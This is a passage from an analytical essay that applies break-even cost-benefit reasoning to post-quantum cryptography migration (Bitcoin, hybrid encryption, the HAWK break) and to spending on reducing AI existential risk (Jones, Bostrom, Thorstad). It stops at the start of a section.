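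Valsorda's third reason is the standard of security that users expect. Cryptographers usually aim to keep an attacker's chance of success below 2⁻³², or about one in 4 billion, even after an enormous amount of computing. A reviewer once objected to one of Valsorda's designs because its chance was 2⁻²⁹, and Valsorda agreed. A 1 per cent chance of total failure is about 43 million times the 2⁻³² limit.

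This comparison is less persuasive than it looks, because a slightly longer key or tag is enough to meet the 2⁻³² standard and adds almost no expense, whereas replacing every signature on the internet is very expensive. The figure also depends on the underlying mathematical problem being hard, and nobody can put the chance that it isn't as low as one in 4 billion. The standard explains why cryptographers find 1 per cent alarming, but deciding whether to act still requires comparing costs and losses.

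Valsorda adds that even if the most likely outcome were no CRQC in our lifetimes, that would be "completely irrelevant", because users want much better than even odds of being secure. Expected-value reasoning supports him. Suppose someone gives 60 per cent to a CRQC never arriving, 35 per cent to its arriving after 2035 and 5 per cent to its arriving earlier. For a secret that has to last until 2035, only the 5 per cent matters. Moving the 35 per cent into "never" would raise "never" to 95 per cent without changing the decision.

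### A calculation for Bitcoin

Neha Narula, who runs the Digital Currency Initiative at MIT, explicitly applied expected-value reasoning to Bitcoin in April 2026. Bitcoin uses elliptic-curve signatures to establish who may spend a coin. To protect it from a quantum computer capable of breaking those signatures, users would have to agree on new rules, wallet makers would have to support them, and owners would have to move their coins to new addresses.

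Narula multiplies two probabilities. She takes 10 per cent as the chance that a CRQC exists by 2030, and 50 per cent as the chance that Bitcoin has not finished upgrading by then:

**0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05**

These numbers give a 5 per cent chance that a quantum computer stops Bitcoin working in 2030. She presents the figures as examples and invites readers to substitute their own. The 50 per cent is her judgement, which she considers generous, and is based partly on Bitcoin's last major rule change, which took three years and ten months from proposal to activation.

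The 10 per cent figure has a weaker basis than it first seemed. Narula originally attributed it to Google's paper on elliptic curves, with a date of 2029, but corrected this on 3 April because the paper contains no such forecast. The basis is an informed remark by one co-author, who suggested that he wouldn't bet against a 10 per cent chance by 2030.

Multiplying the two numbers is correct only if the 50 per cent is the chance of a late upgrade *given that a CRQC arrives by 2030*. That could differ a lot from the chance of a late upgrade in general. If a CRQC is on its way, people will probably see machines improve in the years before, and fear would speed up the upgrade. If that cut the chance of being late to, say, 30 per cent, the risk would fall to 3 per cent. But a CRQC in 2030 would also be early, leaving less time to react. A warning in 2028 would be too late for an upgrade that takes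 four years. If that raised the chance of being late to 80 per cent, the risk would be 8 per cent. Which effect is larger depends mostly on how much warning there would be.

Bernstein, the cryptographer who coined the phrase "post-quantum cryptography" in 2003, thinks the public might get no warning before a quantum computer can break today's encryption. His *As expensive as a plane flight* (2025) replies to a 2023 essay by Edward Parker, who argued that nobody could keep such a machine secret, partly because it might draw 125 megawatts, about as much as a Boeing 747 in flight. Bernstein answers that one long flight's worth of energy is no obstacle to a government. Parker's figure assumed 20 million qubits at about 6 watts each. At the same power per qubit, Gidney's later design with a million qubits would need about 6 megawatts, far less than a large data centre.

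Bernstein's median estimate is that secret attackers are three years ahead of the public, though one year or five wouldn't surprise him. If he is right, a public demonstration in 2030 would mean that somebody had been breaking keys since about 2027. He has solid evidence of secret work, because documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed an 80-million-dollar programme at the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents show very little about how far the NSA got, so the three-year figure is a guess. Even so, the possibility of such a lead makes it risky to count on a visible threat to speed up the upgrade.

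Narula's second factor explains why the same quantum computer threatens some systems much more than others. She puts the chance that secure web connections fail to upgrade in time close to zero, because a few companies can update most of the software. Upgrading Bitcoin is harder because thousands of independent users have to agree to it.

### The case that quantum code-breaking is hype

Peter Gutmann, a computer scientist at the University of Auckland, thinks the whole effort to prepare for quantum attacks on encryption is a mistake. He has argued this since July 2024 in a set of slides, *Why Quantum Cryptanalysis is Bollocks*, in which he promises not to appeal to authority, which Valsorda relies on.

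Gutmann's main evidence is the record of numbers that quantum computers have factored. Experimenters used Shor's algorithm to factor 15 in 2001 and 21 in 2012, but failed to factor 35 in 2019. *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records* (Gutmann and Neuhaus, 2025) explains that even the successes relied on knowing the factors in advance. The experimenters used that knowledge to simplify the circuit, which reduced the qubits required from 8 and 10, respectively, to 2. With the same trick, two qubits are enough to factor a 20,000-digit number whose factors are already known.

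Other claimed records used numbers that were easy to factor. In one case, researchers announced that they had factored 2,048-bit numbers, but the two factors were only 2 or 6 apart, so they could be found easily by starting from the square root. Gutmann and Neuhaus factored the same kind of number on an emulated 1981 home computer in the equivalent of about 16.5 seconds. They also matched the records for 15 and 21 by having a dog bark three times, since 3 is a factor of both.

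All this is funny, and it is a fair criticism of the announcements. Gutmann's next step is much weaker. He draws a line through the two data points and finds that quantum computers will catch up with ordinary ones in about two thousand years. Bernstein compares this to somebody in the 1950s plotting the height of every landing so far and concluding that a Moon landing was thousands of years away. The graph would have stayed flat until 1959, when the Soviet probe Luna 2 hit the Moon. An engineer would have learned more from graphs of rocket power and steering accuracy.

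For quantum computers, the corresponding measures are the number of qubits and their error rate. Until both are good enough for large-scale error correction, a machine can factor only tiny numbers, however fast the hardware is improving. Once they are good enough, going from a 1,024-bit key to a 2,048-bit key takes a bigger machine of the same kind. Steady hardware progress should therefore produce years of demonstrations with no practical use, and then, quite suddenly, broken keys. Valsorda quotes Aaronson as saying that asking when somebody will factor 35 is like asking the Manhattan Project physicists in 1943 when they would produce a small nuclear explosion.

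The reply removes Gutmann's reason for thinking the probability is tiny, but it doesn't show that the probability is high. It also means that people who wait for the most easily understood sign of progress may see it too late to act on it.

Bernstein examines several other reasons for investing little. The physicist Mikhail Dyakonov argued that a 1,000-qubit machine would have to control 2¹⁰⁰⁰ continuous quantities, more than the number of particles in the observable universe. Bernstein replies that describing 1,000 random bits in a laptop takes just as many probabilities, which doesn't stop the laptop from working. The mathematician Gil Kalai conjectured that errors in a quantum computer will always synchronise in a way that defeats error correction. Bernstein can find no explanation of how this would defeat quantum error correction but not the error correction in ordinary Wi-Fi. Google's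 2024 result on error correction is evidence against Kalai's conjecture but doesn't quite refute it, because the conjecture doesn't specify how large the remaining error must be.

Bernstein, who has worked on conventional encryption for decades, says he hopes quantum computing will fail. He concedes that some unknown physical effect could still prevent it, or that manufacturing could prove too hard for the next hundred years. But he concluded in the early 2000s that "maybe" is no excuse for a lack of preparation.

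Gutmann's better argument is that engineers who prepare for quantum computers are not fixing the ordinary software flaws that criminals exploit every day. He compares this work to Schwerer Gustav, a 1,350-ton German gun of the Second World War that needed thousands of men and missed one fort with all 13 of its shots. He also doubts that recorded traffic is worth much. Web connections use trillions of fresh keys a year, and he cites a German government study that estimated that breaking one 2,048-bit key would take 100 days and 4 million euros of electricity.

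At that price nobody would decrypt shopping orders, but an attacker can choose which keys to break, and Valsorda notes that even one key a month could be catastrophic. The argument about neglected software flaws is stronger, because neglecting them adds to C, the cost of the precaution. It may well be decisive for a small firm with unpatched servers, but it is weaker where the new encryption arrives with a routine software update. Bernstein notes that OpenSSH, a popular tool for managing remote computers, switched in 2022, so at least some of the work is easier than its reputation suggests.

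When somebody asks "But what if you're wrong?", Gutmann replies that he is only reporting facts about past experiments. The facts are right, but they don't answer the question, because a decision about the 2030s needs a probability for the 2030s. Other sceptics are willing to give weight to such a probability, even a small one. Stephen Farrell (2024), replying to Gutmann on a mailing list, mostly agreed with him but thought protecting key agreement was still worthwhile, because the possible harm was so great, though very unlikely.

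In *Quantum Y2K*, John D. Cook also doubts that quantum computing will become practical but wants the world to prepare for it. He compares it to the year 2000 problem, when old programs that stored years as two digits were at risk of failing. Little went wrong, and many people decided that the fear had been overblown, but the world had spent about half a trillion dollars on repairs. The comparison shows how preparation can make a threat look exaggerated in hindsight, but it is less useful for estimating the odds, because everybody knew when the year 2000 would come.

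### Replacements can fail too

Cook nevertheless advises organisations not to rush if they can avoid it, because confidence in a new encryption method takes years to build. This leads to the strongest objection to Valsorda, which is that if nobody can put the chance of a CRQC by 2030 below 1 per cent, nobody may be able to put the chance that someone breaks the replacement below 1 per cent either.

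Switching to quantum-resistant encryption can introduce new risks. SIKE, a method for agreeing on keys, had reached a late stage of NIST's competition when researchers broke it in 2022. The attack took about an hour on a laptop. An organisation that had switched entirely to SIKE to guard against a quantum computer nobody yet has would have been vulnerable to attack from an ordinary computer.

A second case, in July 2026, involved HAWK, a proposed digital signature method. HAWK was one of nine candidates in the third round of another NIST competition and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its AI model Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The person supervising the model was not a specialist in lattices and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

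HAWK hides a very regular lattice by transforming it, and an attacker has to undo the transformation. Two mathematicians, Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles, had already proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would make this much easier, but they didn't know how to find one. Claude found a way, which reduced the expected work of attacking HAWK-256 from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK-256 is a small version that the designers had published as a target. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack takes under four hours on a 96-core server.

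The versions of HAWK meant for real use remained impractical to break, although the estimated number of operations needed to break HAWK-512 fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸. Doubling the key size would have restored the lost security, but HAWK's appeal was its small size, and its designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published.

Anthropic has an interest in advertising what its model can do, but the HAWK team confirmed the attack. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said that several earlier attacks had come very close and that a human researcher reached similar results later the same week. He and Anthropic agree that the weakness is specific to HAWK and doesn't affect the lattice methods NIST has already standardised.

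These cases don't show how likely ML-KEM is to fail. Gutmann says that nearly half of NIST's candidates have been broken, but the competition exists to break the weak ones before anyone uses them, and ML-KEM survived. Valsorda adds that lattice methods are older now than elliptic curves were when first deployed, and that the NSA has approved ML-KEM and ML-DSA for top secret material. Still, he is again deferring to experts, who are confident but have no proof. The cryptographer Matthew Green is more cautious in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). He thinks too few people have studied these problems for anyone to be certain that no good attack remains, and that AI has plenty of room to make progress on them. He says the same of older methods such as RSA, so an organisation that keeps using them isn't safe from such discoveries either.

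The break-even rule can include this danger. Let f be the additional probability that somebody breaks the replacement with an ordinary computer, compared with the old method. If the loss would again be L, and if we ignore the small chance that both methods fail, replacing the old encryption outright is worthwhile when

**p × r × L > C + f × L**

Dividing by r × L gives the new break-even probability:

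**p > C / (r × L) + f / r**

A hypothetical bank would lose 1 billion dollars if an attacker broke its encryption. Replacing the encryption costs 5 million dollars and removes 80 per cent of the quantum risk. If the replacement can't fail, the break-even probability is 5 million divided by 800 million, or about 0.6 per cent, so Valsorda's 1 per cent justifies the switch. If f is also 1 per cent, the break-even probability rises to about 1.9 per cent, and a 1 per cent chance of a CRQC no longer justifies the switch. The bank would pay 5 million dollars and accept 10 million in expected losses from the new method to avoid 8 million in expected losses from the old one.

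So the objection succeeds against a plan to replace the old encryption outright if the only reason is a 1 per cent chance. Supporters of that plan have to argue that a CRQC is clearly more probable than a break of the new method. Valsorda believes it is, but being unable to rule out a CRQC doesn't show that.

### Hybrid encryption as a hedge

Hybrid encryption avoids the problem for key agreement. Two computers run an elliptic-curve exchange and a post-quantum exchange such as ML-KEM side by side, then combine the two resulting secrets into one key. An attacker who learns only one of the secrets can't calculate the key.

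A connection that uses both ML-KEM and an elliptic curve stays protected as long as one of them holds, even if somebody breaks ML-KEM on a laptop next year or builds a CRQC that breaks the elliptic curve. The attacker needs both to fail, and in that case an organisation that had kept its old encryption would have been exposed anyway. Cook notes that if the new method disappoints, you are no worse off than with the old one alone.

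The danger of a failed replacement therefore moves to the other side of the inequality, where it only makes the protection slightly less effective. If the two failures are independent, a hybrid is worthwhile when

**p × r × (1 − f) × L > C**

Suppose the hybrid costs the hypothetical bank 6 million dollars instead of 5 million, because it has to run both methods. The break-even probabilities are then as follows, with every number illustrative:

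| Chance that the replacement fails (f) | Break-even, outright replacement | Break-even, hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.63% | 0.75% |
| 1% | 1.88% | 0.76% |
| 4% | 5.63% | 0.78% |

Outright replacement is slightly better than the hybrid if the new method is certain to hold, but the hybrid is much better if there is even a little doubt. The bank hardly needs to know f. In every row, a 1 per cent chance of a CRQC is enough to justify acting.

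Gutmann mocks hybrids as an admission that cryptographers don't trust their own replacements. That is a fair description, and this distrust is the reason to use hybrids. A better objection is that more code means more places for mistakes, and a bad enough mistake could expose a connection that the old software would have protected. Valsorda, who specialises in implementing and testing such code, expects few bugs because ML-KEM is easier to program safely than the methods it replaces.

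Signatures are harder to hedge than key agreement. Valsorda thinks hybrids made sense for key agreement, where the combined key is temporary and easy to handle. A hybrid signature needs a permanent pair of keys that every program must recognise, and one draft standard lists 18 combinations. He would skip hybrid signatures and move straight to ML-DSA, because he thinks the delay is more dangerous than the risk that ML-DSA is broken before a CRQC arrives. Farrell, by contrast, wishes people would relax about signatures.

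Valsorda's choice keeps the f × L term for signatures, but the loss may be smaller than it would be for encrypted messages. If researchers publish a break of ML-DSA, organisations can stop accepting its signatures and switch to another scheme, so forgeries are a danger mainly until then. Replacing broken encryption doesn't protect messages that attackers have already recorded.

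## What reducing AI risk is worth, for people alive now and for the long future

Valsorda never estimated the financial cost of broken encryption, but much of the damage would be financial. The main loss in an AI catastrophe would be lives, so comparing it with the cost of a precaution requires putting a dollar value on a life. Governments already do this when they decide which safety rules are worth their cost.

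### Putting a price on a small risk of death

The value of a statistical life is the amount of money people give up to avoid a small risk of death, divided by the size of that risk. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay 1,000 dollars to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay 10 million dollars to prevent one death on average, so that is the value of a statistical life in this group. It isn't the price of any particular person's life, or an amount that anyone in the group has agreed to die for.

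Shulman and Thornley describe two ways to estimate the value of a statistical life. Researchers can ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, which is the usual method in Europe. They can also look at what people already pay for bicycle helmets and smoke alarms, and at how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. American agencies rely mainly on wages. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

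The people in these studies faced tiny risks of death, often around 1 in 10,000. What they would pay to avoid those risks can't be scaled up in proportion to much larger ones. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk can't pay $5 million to avoid an even chance of death. Estimates for AI apply the same rate to risks of about 1 in 100, where the implied payment already exceeds most people's annual income and the risk is far larger than those typical of the studies.

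### Jones's short calculation

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes 10 million dollars as the value of a statistical life. He takes 1 per cent as the risk that AI kills everyone over the next decade or two, which he considers a reasonable benchmark given what experts say in surveys. Then he multiplies:

**10,000,000 dollars × 0.01 = 100,000 dollars per person**

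US GDP per person is about 85,000 dollars, so removing the risk would be worth more than a year's output. Jones puts this at 5 to 10 per cent of income a year if it is spread over 10 to 20 years. The calculation leaves out future generations.

Jones compares this with Covid-19. The United States lost nearly 4 per cent of GDP as people cut back their economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. If Americans gave up that much for a 0.3 per cent risk, a similar effort against a larger risk might be worthwhile. Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4 per cent was the ideal amount. In an earlier model, he and two colleagues estimated that people would be willing to give up 28 per cent of GDP to avoid Covid, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44 per cent.

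The comparison shows that a society will make sacrifices of this size. It is less useful for deciding what to spend on AI, because staying at home was a known way to slow a virus. The 100,000 dollars is the value of removing the whole risk, so a programme that removes a tenth of it is worth 10,000 dollars.

### The full model

Jones's model adds this missing input, the share of the risk that spending removes. A typical American gives up some share of income every year until a single moment of danger, ten years away in the baseline. Money can remove only part of the risk. Let a be the share that it could ever remove, b the fraction of that share that one whole year's GDP would eliminate, and n the number of years' worth of GDP spent. In simplified notation, the fraction of the risk removed is

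**r = a × (1 − (1 − b)ⁿ)**

Jones assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years comes to 1.58 years' GDP, which removes two-thirds of the removable part. This cuts the total risk by a third, from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. In the model, this is the best amount to spend, because beyond it a person would gain more from another dollar of consumption than from another dollar spent on safety.

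The table gives Jones's results when he changes one input at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Money could remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| Money could remove up to 80% of the risk | 20.8 | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable part | 7.2 | 0.93% |
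| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable part | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| Value of life 5 million dollars | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| Danger comes after 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78% |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56% |

The best amount to spend on safety falls if the spending is either less or more effective than in the baseline. If spending a year's GDP eliminates only 20 per cent of the removable part of the risk, safety is poor value, and if it eliminates 80 per cent, less money is needed. The best amount is zero if the spending is five times less effective than in the baseline, or if the initial risk is 0.1 per cent.

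Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random, including an initial risk from 0 to 2 per cent. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent. These shares depend on the ranges Jones chose for the inputs, so they aren't the odds that spending 1 per cent of GDP would be right.

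The results are hard to reconcile with the value of $10 million per life used to calculate them. Annual consumption per American is about $56,000, so spending 15.8 per cent of it for ten years costs each person about $88,000. This lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life, so the supposedly best programme costs more than twice its benefit.

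The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. The model uses ten years of contributions to calculate the reduction in risk, but only one year of lost consumption to calculate the sacrifice. With ten years in both calculations, the best level of spending at the baseline values is zero, and the break-even probability for the first dollar rises from about 0.24 to about 2.4 per cent.

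Jones's short calculation doesn't have this problem, and it can answer the more modest question of what share of the risk a programme has to remove to be worth its cost. The programme breaks even once p × r × L > C, where p is the probability of catastrophe, r is the share of that risk the programme removes, L is the loss, valued at 10 million dollars per person, and C is the programme's cost. The calculation doesn't discount future costs and benefits.

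| Spending every year for ten years | Cost per person | r needed if the risk is 1% | r needed if the risk is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of GDP | 850 dollars | 0.85% | 0.17% |
| 1% of GDP | 8,500 dollars | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| 5% of GDP | 42,500 dollars | 42.5% | 8.5% |

So Jones could still be right that spending 1 per cent of GDP a year is usually justified, but only if the money would remove about a twelfth of a 1 per cent risk. He told Gilson (2026), who was writing for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

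### A smaller programme, and the evidence for r

Shulman and Thornley start from a list of projects instead of a share of GDP. Their package for the US government would cost less than 400 billion dollars over ten years. Most of that is for preventing pandemics, and at most 10 billion is for AI safety and governance. They assume that the whole package would lower the probability of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in four steps:

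1. With at least five billion deaths among fewer than nine billion people, each American's chance of dying in a global catastrophe is at least 5/9.
2. The package therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At 7 million dollars a life, the bottom of the official range, those lives are worth 1.27 trillion dollars.
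4. If the whole benefit comes at the end of the decade, discounting it at 7 per cent a year reduces it to 646 billion dollars.

The benefit exceeds the cost of 400 billion dollars even though every assumption is unfavourable to the package. About 80 per cent of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and their share of the benefit, 517 billion dollars, exceeds the cost on its own. With the inputs that Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable, including a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefit is over 8 trillion dollars.

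They defend the 0.1 percentage points with a thought experiment about a huge number of worlds that match ours in everything we know but vary in everything else. They claim the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of these worlds. The thought experiment makes the claim easier to understand but isn't evidence for it. Jones has no measurement either. He assumes values for a and b and tries a wide range of each.

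The two sets of assumptions differ widely. In Jones's baseline, 400 billion dollars would remove about 0.5 per cent of the risk. Shulman and Thornley put the total risk this decade at about 1.85 per cent, so their package would remove about 5 per cent of that risk. If their r were ten times smaller, the package would fail their own test.

Some of the gap may be real, because the first few billion dollars can go to the most promising projects, which strengthens the case for small programmes. Jones's formula barely allows for this, since its returns only start to fall noticeably once spending reaches a large fraction of a year's GDP. On Shulman and Thornley's conservative figures, the 10 billion dollars for AI would pay for itself by lowering the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points. Ord's estimate of one in ten per century is about 1 per cent per decade, so the work would have to remove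 roughly 1/700 of the risk in a decade. Most critics would probably accept that it could, unless they expect the work to backfire.

### When caution means forgoing growth and longer lives

Jones's 2025 model assumes that AI arrives regardless of how much anyone spends. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024) examines when people should keep developing AI and when they should stop. Stopping costs little in salaries or equipment, but it means giving up whatever AI would have added to incomes and health.

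Markus Academy (2023) outlines a simple version from one of Jones's talks. A planner chooses how many years to use AI to maximise the probability of survival multiplied by the utility of consumption. Each year of use raises both consumption and the chance of extinction.

Suppose that AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year, that each year of use carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction, and that a year of life today is worth six times what a person consumes in it. Suppose also that every doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last (logarithmic utility). In units of today's annual consumption, another year of growth then adds 0.1 to the value of a year of life. After t years, that value is 6 + 0.1t, and the expected loss from another year of AI is 1 per cent of it. Gain and loss are equal when 0.01 × (6 + 0.1t) = 0.1, which gives t = 40. A planner would therefore use AI for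 40 years and accept about a one-in-three chance of extinction over that time.

If extra consumption loses its value faster, as it does in Jones's 2025 model, the planner in this example stops after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4 per cent. The growth rate and the danger are the same in both cases.

Another forty years of life may be worth as much as the first forty, whereas a second house is worth less than the first. *The AI Dilemma* therefore finds much larger risks worth taking if AI also reduces mortality. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarises this result as showing that explosive growth outweighs the existential risk only if utility is close to logarithmic or people expect large gains in life expectancy.

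The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the second possibility to its limit. He counts only people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. If AI could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching such a system at once, with a probability x of killing everybody, raises life expectancy if

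**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40**

That holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Häggström's *full speed ahead* calls the position abhorrent in present circumstances. The 97 per cent result depends on treating a life of 1,400 years as 35 times as good as one of 40, and on the only choice being to launch now or never. If people discount future years by 3 per cent annually, the limit falls to about 44 per cent at the same mortality rates. Bostrom also considers delay, and finds that waiting for safety research is often worthwhile, though usually for less than ten years.

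Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use other assumptions and reach a far stricter limit. They find that a planner should develop transformative AI only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28 per cent, even if AI raises growth to 30 per cent a year. If nobody can stop AI's development, the planner would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to avoid a risk of about 1 per cent.

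The highest acceptable risk ranges from 0.28 to 97 per cent among authors who all weigh AI's benefits against the risk of extinction. Much of the disagreement is about what AI would do for people if it went well, above all whether it would greatly extend their lives. This disagreement matters much more for proposals to stop or delay AI than for safety research, which can go ahead without postponing cures.

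### Counting everyone who might ever live

Counting future people changes the calculation far more than any of these choices. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many there could be if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. The supercluster has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10¹⁰ people, 10²³ could live at once, and every second of delay in settling it would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If minds were simulated instead of biological, every century of delay would lose about 10³⁸ potential lives.

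Bostrom concludes from these numbers that reducing existential risk matters more than developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of the total, while extinction loses all of it. One per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, so lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

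An L of this size swamps the other three inputs. Suppose 10²³ people live in each century for a billion years, which makes 10³⁰ lives. Take an absurdly bad precaution that would cost the lives of all 8 billion people on Earth and remove only a millionth of the risk. Its break-even probability is

**8 × 10⁹ / (10⁻⁶ × 10³⁰) = 8 × 10⁻¹⁵**

or less than one in 100 trillion. At a risk of 1 per cent, the precaution would pass even if its cost were a thousand times higher and both p and r were a thousand times lower. Whether anyone should accept such a conclusion is the problem of fanaticism.

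The calculation also assumes that a life that never begins counts as a loss. Bostrom also considers the view that only people who exist or will exist matter. If none of them could live long enough to benefit from settling space, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive. On this view, he considers preventing extinction very important but not completely dominant over other goals, since poverty and disease cause losses on a similar scale.

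Shulman and Thornley object to basing public policy on the larger number. A government that acted on it would cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk, and would soon lose voters' support. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would achieve almost as much and that people would accept it. Their objection is about policy and doesn't settle whether the number is right.

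### Why a high risk makes the future worth less

In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad disputes how much reducing existential risk is worth. He accepts expected-value reasoning and the importance of future people, but points out that humanity has to survive every later century to reach the long future. Someone who thinks extinction is likely this century needs a reason to think it will be unlikely afterwards.

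In his simplest model, which comes from Ord, every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, p. An action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f (called r above) and does not change the risk in later centuries. Let W be the expected value of the future.

- If humanity survives this century, it gains v and then faces the same prospects again, so W = (1 − p) × (v + W).
- Solving for W gives v × (1 − p) / p. Surviving this century is therefore worth v + W = v / p.
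- The action raises the chance of surviving this century by f × p.
- Its value is f × p × v / p, which is **f × v**.

The risk p cancels out. If the risk is 20 per cent per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth lowers it by two percentage points, but the future it protects is worth only five centuries, so the gain is 0.1v. At 1 per cent, the same cut lowers the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, but the gain is again 0.1v because the future is worth a hundred centuries. Even removing this century's risk completely is worth no more than one century of human life.

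If the action instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.5v when the risk is 0.2 per cent, but 0.005v when it is 20 per cent.

A one-century cap is still high by ordinary standards. A century for 8 billion people is 800 billion years of life, so cutting the risk by a millionth would be worth 800,000 years. Thorstad's own example is an action that cuts the risk by a trillionth, which would be worth less than one year of life, and helping several people out of poverty may well be better. Under this model, reducing the risk no longer has astronomical value, but there is still a strong case for any precaution that noticeably lowers it.

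Thorstad then makes the assumptions more favourable. If the value of each century grows linearly, the gain is f × v / p, so cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5v at 20 per cent risk but 49,950v at 0.2 per cent. Cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth in this and every future century is worth just 0.56v. In each case, the value becomes very large only if the risk is low.

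### The time of perils

The way to combine high risk now with an enormous future is to suppose that the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan called such a period a "time of perils", in which a civilisation has the power to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to control it. Suppose the period lasts N centuries at risk p, after which the risk falls to q and stays there. The value of cutting this century's risk by f is then

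**f × v × (1 − (1 − p)ᴺ) + f × p × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹ × S**

where S, the value of the safe future, is v × (1 − q) / q. The first part can never exceed one century's value. The second part is the extra chance of surviving this century, multiplied by the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries and by the value of the safe future. Thorstad's results for a one-tenth cut, with p at 20 per cent, are:

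| Later risk per century (q) | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

The dangerous period has to be short because few civilisations would survive a long one. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of one weekend with one who faces the same risk every day for a year. The first has good reason to spend heavily on survival, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

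The later risk also has to be extremely low. If it stays constant at q per century, humanity can expect to last about 1/q centuries. For humanity to expect to last the billion years in Bostrom's calculation, or 10 million centuries, q would have to be about one in 10 million.

Thorstad examines three reasons to expect such a fall. Humanity might become wiser, but the changes he considers are too small to reduce risk that much. Uniting all nations, for example, would multiply the population each government cares about by at most twenty. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but Ord estimates the total natural risk at one in ten thousand per century, and a hostile superintelligence that controlled the Earth could presumably reach Mars.

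The reason he takes most seriously is economic. As societies get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should spend more on safety. In a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, risk rises and then falls towards zero for this reason. A reader makes a similar argument in a comment on the online post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*. Thorstad replies that the danger in Aschenbrenner's model comes from consumption, whereas the danger from AI and engineered diseases comes from new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the ideal amount on safety, but in practice each country would rather leave the expense to others.

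### Replies that depend on AI

Thorstad leaves aside one further possibility, that AI itself ends the time of perils. *Extinction risk and longtermism* bases its reply on this possibility, arguing that humanity faces the danger from superintelligence only once, rather than every century. Either superintelligence proves impossible, or it arrives and humanity survives or dies out. If humanity survives, a benign superintelligence might then protect it from every other danger.

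If the high risk p comes only once and the risk in every later century is q, the value of cutting the first risk by a fraction f is f × p × v / q. Here p no longer cancels, so a greater danger from AI makes preventing it more valuable. A higher risk in later centuries makes it less valuable, because q is in the denominator.

This is probably the best reply to Thorstad, but it needs both of its parts.

 

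Suppose the risk from AI is 10 per cent and a programme removes a hundredth of it. If engineered pandemics remain as dangerous as Ord thinks, at about 3 per cent per century, the programme is worth about three years of human existence, or 0.033v, where v is the value of one century. If AI instead cuts all other risks to a total of 0.01 per cent per century, the programme is worth 10v. Most of the astronomical value therefore depends on what AI does after humanity survives its arrival, which is harder to predict than the arrival.

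*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that the future needn't be long to be valuable. Advanced technology might create an immense amount of welfare in a short time, even if extinction follows. The case for reducing risk would then not depend on a time of perils, because v, the value of a century, would no longer be roughly constant. But the paper doesn't estimate how likely this is, and its argument needs only a small credence because the supposed payoff is so large.

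### Which precautions pass

The break-even rule's results vary by precaution and by whether the long future counts. The thresholds below for present lives use the figures already given. The long-future column uses Bostrom's exchange rate of one percentage point for 10 million years, which assumes that later risk falls very low.

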